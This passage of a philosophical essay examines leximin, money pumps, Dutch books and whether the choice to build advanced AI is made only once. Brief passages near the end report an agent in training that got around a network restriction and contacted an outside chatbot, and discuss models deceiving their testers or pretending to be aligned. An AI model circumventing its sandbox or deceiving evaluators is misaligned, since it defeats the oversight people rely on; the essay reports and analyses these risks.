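The agent would accept A at that point, so refusing the fee means ending up with {1, 2, 4}. They prefer {1, 2, 9} to this, but the fee is due in every state, so paying it would change the possible outcomes to {0.9, 1.9, 8.9}. The agent refuses because paying lowers the worst outcome from 1 to 0.9, and they would refuse any other fee due in every state, however small.

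Leximin prefers {1, 2, 9} to {1, 2, 4} because of the outcomes above their shared worst case. This preference has no margin, since any sure payment for {1, 2, 9} would lower its worst case below 1. Gustafsson has a weaker margin assumption, in which the victim pays only with some probability, but it fails here too, because even a small chance of paying 0.1 when the outcome is 1 lowers the worst case to 0.9.

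The same thing happens with the circle. Someone who holds the option of building and follows the merging version won't pay the dean's upfront fee, because building would then have a worst outcome of −1, while pausing has a worst outcome of 0. They end up with the ordinary pause, which they rank below building, but they haven't paid anything.

A more careful exploiter could make the fee of 0.1 due only if the outcome is the best one, 9. Paying then leaves {1, 2, 8.9}, which the agent prefers to {1, 2, 4}. Similarly, someone caught in the circle will pay a fee that is due only if humanity survives. Neither agent is certain to lose anything, so these schemes don't violate the Principle of Unexploitability. But the agents may have to pay for something they could have kept for free, and they can't gain by paying. I think that counts against both versions of the rule.

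Gustafsson's 2020 paper also uses a stricter standard, under which you shouldn't follow one plan when you prefer the prospect of another available plan. The agent who ends up with {1, 2, 4} violates this standard even without paying a fee, because they could have kept {1, 2, 9} by refusing both offers.

### Why leximin never leads to a sure loss

The exploiter's difficulty is a general one. Consider any rule that always prefers the option with the better worst outcome, however it breaks ties. Someone who follows such a rule and uses backward induction can't end up with a sure loss in any finite series of choices:

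1. At the last choice, they take an option whose worst outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative.
2. At each earlier choice, they predict what they will do later and again take an option whose worst outcome is at least as good as any other's. If chance decides which choice they face next, the worst outcome overall is the worst one across all the possibilities, so improving the worst outcome of any branch can never make it worse.
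3. The plan they carry out therefore has a worst outcome at least as good as that of every other available plan.
4. Suppose plan X would leave them worse off than plan Y in every state. In the state where Y does worst, X does even worse, so X has a worse worst outcome than Y.
5. They therefore never carry out X.

This covers maximin, state-by-state leximin, the two versions that can reverse, and stochastic leximin. Stochastic leximin ranks the option with the better worst outcome higher, because that option has no chance of the other's worst outcome.

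Gustafsson acknowledges in a note, citing Kacper Kowalczyk's unpublished manuscript *Pumping Discontinuity*, that stochastic leximin can't be money-pumped in a way that leads to a sure loss. Nor can its followers be money-pumped by the exploiter who charges only when things go well. Because stochastic leximin satisfies Independence, its followers later make the choices they would have wanted to make from the start. They never follow a plan that is worse than another in some states and better in none, since they would always rank the other plan higher.

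An agent who follows Buchak's moderate rule can be pumped in this way, but one who follows the far more extreme stochastic leximin cannot, so violating an axiom doesn't always expose an agent to a sure loss. If avoiding sure losses were the only test of rationality, people who worry about extinction would be safer following the extreme rule.

### The Lexi-Pessimist Pump

Stochastic leximin violates only Continuity, so a critic needs an argument for that axiom. Gustafsson offers one, which he calls the Lexi-Pessimist Pump.

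Suppose humanity faces a future worth 60, except for a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, which is worth 0. An exploiter offers to remove the risk for a fee of 5, which would leave a future worth 55 for certain. An agent who follows stochastic leximin must accept, because accepting eliminates the risk of extinction. They would have to accept even if the risk were one in a trillion trillion.

To prevent the original risk, the agent gives up a twelfth of the value of the future, which is about 83 billion times the expected loss of 60 × 10⁻¹² units. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, leaving future generations aside.

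Other rules also recommend paying to remove the risk, but the maximum payment they allow falls as the risk gets smaller.

| Risk of extinction removed | Expected value | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | Stochastic leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.6 | 1.2 | Anything below 60 |
| One in a million | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | Anything below 60 |
| One in a trillion | 0.00000000006 | 0.00000000012 | Anything below 60 |

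Maximin and state-by-state leximin lead to the same choice as stochastic leximin here, because removing the risk raises the worst outcome from 0 to 60 minus the fee.

This isn't a sure loss, because in the one case in a trillion where humanity would have gone extinct, the agent is much better off for having paid. The exploiter is in effect selling insurance at an enormous markup. Gustafsson therefore needs something stronger than the Principle of Unexploitability to condemn the purchase.

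He proposes the *Principle of Limit Unexploitability*. Roughly, it is irrational to pay a fixed amount when the chance that you get anything for it is as close to zero as you like. Because the amount is fixed, the principle doesn't count against maximising expected value. Someone who maximises expected value will also pay to remove a tiny risk, but they will refuse any given fee if the risk is small enough. A follower of stochastic leximin would pay the exploiter 5 units however small the risk, and in the limit would get nothing in return.

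Gustafsson finds this principle compelling but concedes that it may not be as plausible as the original one, which is why he calls the result "almost a money-pump argument". An ordinary money pump shows that an agent has paid for nothing, whereas here the agent always gets something in return. The critic therefore has to persuade us that what the agent gets isn't worth the price.

The example also assumes that paying removes the risk completely. Suppose instead that a fee of 5 cuts the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the agent thinks extinction is slightly worse when people have also paid the fee, paying creates a 1 percent chance of an outcome worth −5, which is worse than any possible outcome of not paying. Stochastic leximin then forbids this sensible precaution, even though it would prevent four-fifths of the risk. The same reluctance to pay is what protected followers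 of leximin from sure losses. The agent can avoid this problem by treating every extinction as equally bad, but will then pay almost anything for the smallest reduction in risk.

### Infinite differences in value

A defender of leximin can reply that survival is infinitely more valuable than anything the agent gives up for it. If so, no finite fee is too high for even a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump only describes what the agent already believes.

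Gustafsson considers this reply when discussing the reverse of the pump, in which someone pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful. He answers that a person with an infinite preference would presumably pay any finite amount for that chance, which seems fanatical. But he concedes in a note that infinite differences "may be precisely what could justify this kind of fanatic behaviour". So his argument for Continuity is compelling only against people who have no infinite differences in their preferences, or whose infinite differences are irrational.

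That is a large concession in this debate, because anyone who gives survival lexical priority has an infinite difference in their preferences. The pump may make such preferences look unattractive, but it can't by itself show that they are incoherent.

The concession helps stochastic leximin less than it first appears to, because the rule gives lexical priority at every level, even when nobody's survival is at stake. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth 60, 59 and 58, all comfortable futures. Stochastic leximin ranks a certain 59 above a gamble that almost always yields 60 but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of yielding 58. Defending this ranking by appeal to infinite differences requires saying that the step from 58 to 59 is infinitely more important than the step from 59 to 60, which is very hard to believe.

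A defender could give up stochastic leximin and claim lexical priority only for avoiding extinction, while weighing all other outcomes by expected value. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) raises a difficulty for this kind of compromise without using a money pump. He considers someone who, when there is no risk, aims to maximise something continuous, such as lifetime income or social welfare. He argues that, given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, such a person can't accept Continuity for "easy cases" and also hold the common intuition against it when the risk is catastrophic. He also explores an even weaker continuity condition that is compatible with the intuition.

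## Do money pumps and Dutch books count against a choice made only once?

Money pumps and Dutch books usually involve several transactions, so it isn't obvious why they should worry someone making a single choice. The long-run defence of expected value has trouble with single choices because averages need many gambles, and these arguments might fail for a similar reason. Whether they do depends on whether they are warnings about losses or tests of whether a set of beliefs and preferences is consistent.

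### Incoherent odds

Suppose an official is 40 percent confident that alignment will fail and 70 percent confident that it will work. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two figures should add up to 100 percent. A bookmaker who knows both figures can sell the official two tickets. One costs $40 and pays $100 if alignment fails, and the other costs $70 and pays $100 if it works.

| | Alignment fails | Alignment works |
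|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +$60 | −$40 |
| Second ticket | −$70 | +$30 |
| Both tickets | −$10 | −$10 |

Both prices match the official's own beliefs, but together the tickets cost $110 and always pay $100. If the official's two probabilities had added up to less than 100 percent, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the official instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if someone's betting odds violate the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that if the odds obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

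Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that they place no constraints on an agent's preferences. Someone who follows stochastic leximin can have coherent probabilities and still refuse to trade any extra risk of extinction for a better future. The arguments also assume that people regard a bet as fair when its expected value is zero, but a follower of leximin doesn't evaluate bets by their expected value.

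Followers of maximin and both versions of leximin are safe from Dutch books for the same reason that they never suffer a sure loss in a money pump. A Dutch book would make them lose in every state, so it would lower their worst case. If they start with a guaranteed amount, they accept only bets that can't lose.

Refusing any bet that might lose money also protects people whose beliefs are incoherent. If the official followed stochastic leximin and had a guaranteed income, they would refuse both tickets because each might lose money, but the official's probabilities would still add up to 110 percent.

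### Buying prices and selling prices

The statistician Bruno de Finetti, who developed one of the original Dutch book arguments, would have objected to this refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley based a theory on the same doubt thirty years later.

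In Walley's theory, an agent's *lower prevision* for a gamble is the highest price at which they would buy it, and their *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which they would sell it. (Strictly, these are limits that acceptable prices can approach.) The two can differ, and at prices between them the agent neither buys nor sells.

For example, consider a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow.

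| What the agent goes by | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|
| A 30 percent chance of rain | $30 | $30 |
| A chance between 10 and 50 percent | $10 | $50 |
| Only the possible payoffs | $0 | $100 |

In the middle row, the buying price is the lowest expected value the ticket could have, as under the maxmin expected utility rule. The last row is maximin, whose followers never pay more for a gamble than its smallest possible payoff. A follower of stochastic leximin with a guaranteed income would set the same two prices even if they were certain that the chance of rain was 30 percent, so we couldn't infer their beliefs from their bets.

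*Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains two tests for such prices. Prices *avoid sure loss* if no combination of transactions the agent accepts guarantees a loss. They are *coherent* if, in addition, the agent's other acceptable transactions never imply that the agent should pay more for a gamble than the price they set for it. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) gives the maximin prices, which Walley calls the *vacuous* lower prevision, as an example of a coherent lower prevision, so maximin is coherent by this standard.

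We can see why it avoids sure loss by comparing a package of gambles with its parts. If f and g are two gambles,

min(f + g) ≥ min f + min g,

because the two gambles may do badly in different states. The agent never pays more than min f for one and min g for the other, so the package always pays back at least what it cost. But the package may be worth much more to them than the two gambles separately, and this can lead to a different kind of mistake.

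### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that rational people always have precise probabilities. He imagines an agent who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The agent knows in advance that they will receive two offers, one right after the other, and that they won't change their mind about a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

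| Plan | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | $0 | $0 |
| Accept only bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept only bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Accept both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone who maximises expected value accepts A if they think the chance of H is below 60 percent and B if they think it is above 40 percent, so they always accept at least one. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, because accepting both is better than refusing both whatever happens. He doesn't claim that everybody should accept both, since someone nearly certain of H does better in expectation with B alone.

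Someone who follows maximin or leximin and judges each bet separately will refuse both, because either bet could lose $10 and refusing it loses nothing. They end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed them $5.

They don't make this mistake if they look ahead. Once they have accepted A, they will accept B too, because it replaces a possible loss of $10 with a certain gain of $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and get nothing. So they accept A and then B. They don't need to commit to a plan, because at each step they choose the option with the better worst case.

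Elga criticises several rules, including some that compare the lowest expected value each option could have, for allowing people to refuse both bets, A and B. If the chance of H is between 10 and 80 percent, the lowest expected value is −$5 for A alone and −$7.50 for B alone, so an agent who considers the bets separately refuses both. Looking ahead can prevent this too, because an agent who already holds A can raise its lowest expected value from −$5 to $5 by accepting B. Elga's argument works better against rules that treat each bet as optional, such as one of Isaac Levi's, though Levi accepted that his rule allows refusing both. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also disputes Elga's case against imprecise probabilities.

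A more serious problem for leximin arises when the second offer is slightly uncertain. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that nobody offers B. A follower of stochastic leximin must then refuse A and give up an almost certain $5, because they might be left with only A and lose $10. An agent who compares lowest expected values accepts A as long as the chance of missing out on B is below 50 percent. In practice no second offer is completely certain, so looking ahead would rarely help a follower of leximin avoid this problem.

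Gustafsson distinguishes between giving up a sure benefit and being exploited. Suppose someone offers you $1, then $2 instead, then $3, and so on forever. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by continuing a little longer. There is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less, so giving up a sure benefit can't by itself show that someone's preferences are irrational.

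Elga's series contains only two bets, though, and anyone who knows about both can easily take the $5. Refusing both is a mistake that comes from treating each bet as the only one. Someone who really will receive only one offer has no certain $5 to miss.

### If no bookmaker ever comes

There is an obvious objection to treating money pumps and Dutch books as warnings about losses that might really happen. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, notes that no clever bookmakers know his degrees of belief and can force him to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can simply refuse to bet, and that incoherent odds are just as likely to make them money. If the bookmaker had bought the two tickets from our official instead of selling them, the official would have received $110 and paid out $100. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book".

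Extinction makes the warning even less relevant. If failed alignment kills everyone, a ticket that pays $100 in that case is worthless, so the official has no reason to buy it. A government has to either build or pause, but it isn't facing an opponent who can decide which side of each bet it takes.

As warnings, then, these arguments have little force for someone who makes one choice and has no further dealings with anybody. But a choice that is never repeated can still come with an opportunity to trade, and a money pump needs to work only once. In the Independence Money Pump, the agent who follows Buchak's rule pays to bind themselves before a single coin toss and a single decision about building. That could happen even if humanity never faced another decision like it. Governments do sometimes give something up to bind themselves, for instance by signing treaties they can't leave without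 a large loss.

### A fault that nobody exploits

Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who first mentioned Dutch books in connection with degrees of belief, doesn't seem to have meant them as a financial warning. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The philosopher Brian Skyrms reads him as using a cunning bettor to illustrate this inconsistency. On this view, the loss reveals the inconsistency, which is a fault even if no bettor ever exploits it.

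The official's beliefs can cause trouble in this way without any bets, because even a choice made only once can depend on how someone words a question. Suppose the official follows stochastic leximin and thinks pausing carries a 35 percent risk of extinction. If an adviser asks how likely alignment is to fail if they build, the official says 40 percent and decides to pause. If the adviser asks instead how likely alignment is to work, the official says 70 percent, concludes that the risk is only 30 percent, and decides to build.

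The long-run argument fails here because the law of large numbers gives no useful guidance about a single gamble. The structural reading avoids this objection because beliefs or preferences can be inconsistent even if their holder acts on them only once.

Ramsey and Skyrms describe the inconsistency that a Dutch book reveals as a fault in preferences, but Christensen thinks it is a fault in the beliefs themselves. He says that someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" has made a mistake even if they have no preferences. If he is right, Dutch books count against the official's probabilities, not against leximin. A critic of leximin would then need to find the same sort of inconsistency in the preferences it requires.

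State-by-state leximin is easy to criticize because splitting one state into two duplicates can change which option it selects. The choice then depends on how the options are presented, even without an exploiter or a second trade. Stochastic leximin doesn't have this problem.

Someone who follows leximin refuses each of Elga's bets on its own but accepts the pair. They aren't giving the same thing two different values, because each bet protects against the other's losses, so it makes sense for a cautious person to value them more together. The reverse can also be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because if they lost both, they would have to walk home.

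Gustafsson also takes the structural view. He writes that a money-pump argument shows that an otherwise rational agent would, "in some possible situation", pay for something they could have kept for free. As with the professor who pays the dean upfront, his criticism is of the agent's preferences, not the payment.

A sceptic can object that appealing to merely possible situations proves too much, since incoherent people make money in some possible situations and some inconsistencies are excusable. Someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard it was proved has, strictly speaking, incoherent degrees of belief. A mathematician could exploit that person, but we wouldn't call them irrational. Gustafsson avoids part of this objection by requiring that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter not rely on extra knowledge about what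 will happen.

Someone who has a view about this one choice but no preferences about hypothetical trades isn't following leximin. The argument from singularity is an argument for a rule, and a rule covers cases that never come up. If we should pause because any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any other benefit, then the same reason applies when pausing would reduce the risk only from 5.01 percent to 5 percent. We can fairly test the reason against cases like that even if humanity will face only one of them.

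### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different way to avoid money pumps, *resolute choice*, in which people choose a good plan and stick to it even when they would otherwise prefer another option. People who follow stochastic leximin don't need resolute choice, because they already make the choices they would have planned to make, but it could help people who follow more moderate rules.

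In the Independence Money Pump, the agent pays 1 unit because they know they would otherwise switch to pausing after tails. A resolute agent would refuse to pay, build on tails anyway, and keep the unit. This is the best plan available according to the agent's own preferences before the toss.

Gustafsson examines six answers to how the agent could manage this. On the simplest, the agent builds despite preferring to pause. He thinks this is irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything they care about. A defender might reply that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. That comparison made sense before the toss, but afterwards the agent can only choose between building and pausing, and they prefer to pause.

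Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that they want to build when the coin lands tails. Gustafsson replies that if people have to abandon their preferences to escape exploitation, something was wrong with those preferences. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or perhaps adopting the plan makes it impossible to do anything else. But then the agent needs some means of binding themselves, as Odysseus did when his crew tied him to the mast, and in this pump the exploiter is the one who sells it.

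More promisingly, the agent might care about keeping to plans or about not being exploited. Some authors treat this as a preference about the agent's other preferences, but Gustafsson argues that it is an ordinary preference if it affects what the agent chooses. Building according to the plan is then a different outcome from building without one. He objects that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. Once the original reasons for the plan have gone, caring about it is like caring about money already spent.

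Elga makes the same point with Sally, a character who cares only about money. In one situation, she has already refused bet A and is now considering B. In the other, she is offered only B. Her options have the same monetary consequences in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. He says that a rule against breaking plans, without further explanation, is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He admits that he doesn't fully address the large literature on the subject. Someone who follows leximin passes Sally's test because they refuse B in both situations.

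The economist Mark Machina offered an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her, so the mother isn't following a plan for its own sake.

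These objections are fairly persuasive, but a resolute agent keeps the unit that the other agent gives up. If the point of rationality is to get what one wants, it seems odd to call the resolute agent irrational.

However, resolute choice is an awkward defence for people who believe in the argument from singularity. Under resolute choice, the agent should build after tails because building was part of the best plan when heads could still have led to a great future. Someone who thinks a civilization-ending choice should be judged by its own worst case can hardly justify building by what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

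### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley criticises the claim, common in writing about AI safety, that certain theorems show agents are liable to choose *dominated* strategies if they can't be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People infer from this claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

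Thornley found that none of the theorems shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't involve dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps are supposed to supply the missing step, but they rely on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, which someone can deny.

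His main example concerns Completeness. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or subtracted from either one. You own the egg and can swap it for the album. If you do, you can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Your preferences don't rule out either swap, so you might make both and lose a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, you keep the album. If your preferences are transitive and you look ahead, this never requires you to act against them, because you would not go on to a later choice where everything you could get was worse than what you had already turned down. You therefore always have an option the policy allows.

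Gustafsson discusses a similar idea, in which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. He asks why departing from it would be irrational when they have no preference either way. That seems a weak objection to Thornley, who needs only to show that people with incomplete preferences *can* avoid the loss without acting against their preferences.

Thornley also suspects that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms fail if Completeness does, because they assume it. This goes a little too far, because Gustafsson's argument against outright reversals, like the one Buchak's rule produces, doesn't assume Completeness. But he does need it for Transitivity, Continuity and the stronger versions of Independence.

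Stochastic leximin supports Thornley's conclusion more directly than his own example does. Agents who follow it have complete preferences and never choose a dominated plan, but they violate Continuity, so they don't maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense.

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump still applies to a choice made only once, because the exploiter makes only one offer. Critics can object to paying so much to remove such a tiny risk of extinction without mentioning repetition, bookmakers or later trades.

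## Is the choice about advanced AI made only once?

If the decision about advanced AI isn't one-off, the argument from singularity doesn't apply to it. Companies have already released a long series of AI systems, and a developer that pauses can start again. But reversibility, repetition and pooling need to be checked separately, because an irreversible choice can still be one of a series, and a choice made only once can still be pooled with other risks.

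### One try at superintelligence

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that humanity will get only one try at building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. He discusses this using space probes.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had known that nobody could repair it there, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction.

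The Mars Observer, launched in 1992, lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded. Engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry well, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence project could fail in the same ways as the two probes. An error can disable the mechanism meant to correct errors, and a test can differ from the real thing in a way nobody thought important.

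Developers can correct thousands of mistakes in weaker AI systems and still get no second chance if a superintelligence kills everyone. People often reply that we will get many tries, because developers build many systems and fix their faults as they go, but Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition. France could lose any number of skirmishes with German soldiers in 1940 and learn from each, but it couldn't go back and extend its fortifications once Germany had conquered it.

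He adds that the only experiments we can survive are on systems too weak to kill us, and a weak system that reasons well will know that it is weak. Its behavior is therefore a poor guide to what a powerful system would do, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan is poor evidence that someone can be trusted with a billion. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) raises a similar worry about the tests that companies run before releasing a model. The results are informative only if the model isn't deceiving its testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish.

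But we can't infer the odds of success from having only one try. Viking 1 landed safely and ran for six years before the fatal update. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the German invasion of France was also a one-shot plan, and it worked. The odds depend on how hard the task is and how closely earlier attempts resembled it. Another commenter treats "first" as a matter of degree, ranging from the first rocket to leave the atmosphere to the eleventh flight of an identical space capsule.

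### What can weaker systems teach?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier accused Yudkowsky of blurring the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that we can't learn anything about it from earlier failures. Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments say that he accepts the first claim but has never held the second. They say he thinks we won't learn *enough* from those failures.

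Sam Marks replied with a rough model in which each level of AI capability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. People can lower that chance in advance by studying the alignment of weaker systems, using those systems for research, and strengthening the world's defences. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until either a catastrophe happens or AI systems exist that can safely handle the rest. Marks thinks this preparation can change the overall risk substantially and that Yudkowsky has never properly explained why it can't.

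A third participant concluded that the disagreement is about how much of what we learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. That seems right. We can't determine the amount from stories about space probes, but they do show that it may be less than careful engineers expect.

There may also be more than one critical try. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a group that runs wargames about AI development, expects each generation of AI systems to help build the next, with a chance of disaster every time. If there were only one critical try, and the usual amount of overconfidence, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure is

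1 − (2/3)² = 5/9,

or about 56 percent. He also suggests how to make a critical try less dangerous. Realistic tests could mean that it is no longer a first try, and monitoring and backup defences could mean that a failure is no longer critical.

On this view, choices about advanced AI can be both repeated and irreversible. Humanity faces a series of gambles, any of which might end the series, as in gambler's ruin.

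### What irreversibility adds

Extinction is always irreversible, so one commenter asked whether calling AI a "one-shot" extinction problem adds anything to calling it an extinction problem. He gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth.

The best answer in the thread is that a try is critical if it is likely to prevent further tries. If a spacecraft fails to deflect an asteroid and there is time to launch another, the first launch wasn't critical. The asteroid's deadline is a different problem. But if the plan is to build a shield close to Earth, nobody will know whether it works until the asteroid arrives, when it will be too late to build a better one.

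By this test, building a superintelligence is a critical try, because a misaligned one could stop people from building a replacement. Pausing is more like waiting under a deadline, because the pause itself doesn't prevent anyone from building later.

This difference can be a strong reason to pause, and expected value already takes it into account. Our original table gave survival after a pause a value of 60, whatever happened next. Suppose instead that researchers use the pause to work on alignment and developers then build, and that a great future is worth 95 if it arrives late. The pause still carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. If the research cuts the chance of alignment failure from 30 percent to 10 percent, the expected value of waiting and then building is

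0.95 × 0.90 × 95 ≈ 81,

compared with 70 for building now. Waiting is better as long as research brings the chance of failure below about 22 percent. If nobody learns anything during the pause, its value is only about 63, and building now is better.

Economists call this advantage *option value*. Its size depends on how much people would learn and how dangerous waiting is, so it can't justify a rule that always favors caution.

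### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Häggström knows of one "striking predecessor" to the choice to risk everything on the planet. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that they couldn't settle the question by experiment, because a bad result would have left no survivors. But they understood the physics well enough to attempt to calculate the answer.

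It is less clear what they believed at the first test, in July 1945. Häggström says the test went ahead despite a caveat in a report by the physicist Emil Konopinski and colleagues, which found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". However, the report is dated 1946, so the caveat is weak evidence of what anyone thought the summer before.

Other accounts conflict. According to AI Impacts, calculations had already shown that ignition was very unlikely, or at least unlikely enough for the scientists to proceed. But Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in a CSET publication that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the probability as high as 10 percent. He also said that the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after the test.

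It matters which version is true, because a test with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would have been monstrous, while one the physicists had good reason to think was safe might have been defensible. If refusing to test carried no risk of extinction, stochastic leximin would forbid both tests, however small the risk from testing.

A good theory of how an event would happen lets people estimate its probability even if it can happen only once, as with asteroid impacts. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers have no comparable theory and understand what goes on inside their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. If he is right, the probabilities are hard to estimate because the theory is poor, and better theory could improve the estimates without more trials.

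### Releases, pauses and restarts

Once physicists knew that a nuclear explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere, they didn't need to check again before each test. A successful AI release provides much less reassurance, because the next model will be more capable.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements from 2026 show how often the companies revisit the decision. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Later in September, OpenAI announced a wider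 pause affecting its most capable models, after an agent in training had got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot.

These decisions concerned particular models, training runs and tests, not whether to build superintelligence at all, and some of the pauses lasted only weeks. Governments also return to the question whenever they pass, delay or repeal a rule. Someone who wants to use leximin only for one-off choices therefore has to say whether the relevant choice is one release, one company's plans, or everything humanity does with AI.

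Whether the choice is made once or repeatedly affects how much risk seems acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and he put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each release. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each of the 35 could carry only about 0.06 percent.

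A series of mostly reversible steps can also contain one that nobody can undo. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a point after which people couldn't stop an AI system's growth even if they tried. Developers might pass this point without noticing, especially if the system could pretend to be aligned. Suppose exactly one of the next 100 upgrades will cross it, and nobody knows which. Before the series begins, each upgrade has a 1 percent chance of crossing the point, but a developer who makes all 100 is certain to cross it.

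Competition can make stopping difficult even before then. The AI Futures commenter reports that in several wargames, AI systems told the people playing chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The executives overruled them because they feared falling behind rivals.

The choice about advanced AI is repeated, at least for now. A particular step may turn out to be the last, but people will probably have to decide about it much as they decided about earlier steps.

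### Does background uncertainty pool the risk?

Even a choice made only once might be pooled with other things that the chooser cares about. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, makes an argument of this kind using *stochastic dominance*. Prospect X stochastically dominates prospect Y if, for every level of value v,

P(X ≥ v) ≥ P(Y ≥ v),

and the first probability is strictly greater for at least one v. In other words, X has at least as good a chance of reaching any level you choose.

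In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell illustrates stochastic dominance with a card drawn from a pack. One gamble wins a scooter if the card is red, and the other wins it if the card is a club. The second gamble does better if a club comes up, but the first stochastically dominates it because it offers a 50 percent chance of the scooter instead of 25 percent. Almost everyone agrees that we should prefer a dominant prospect, however cautious we are.

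In the build-or-pause example, neither option dominates. Pausing has a 95 percent chance of reaching 60, compared with 70 percent for building, but only building can reach 100.

Tarsney's argument concerns people who judge an option at least partly by the total value of the resulting world, and who are uncertain about the value their choice won't affect, such as how well any distant civilizations are doing. He shows that if this background uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value can come to stochastically dominate its rivals.

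Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. The background value, which the choice doesn't affect, is uncertain, and its probability falls off exponentially in both directions (a *Laplace distribution*). If its standard deviation is above about 2.9 lives, the gamble is more likely than the certain rescue to reach or exceed any given total value.

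Stochastic leximin never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it, so the rescuer would have to gamble even under this extremely cautious rule. Saving nobody is no longer the worst outcome, because the rest of the world could be worse by any amount. The ranking now depends on the chance of a very low total, which the gamble slightly reduces.

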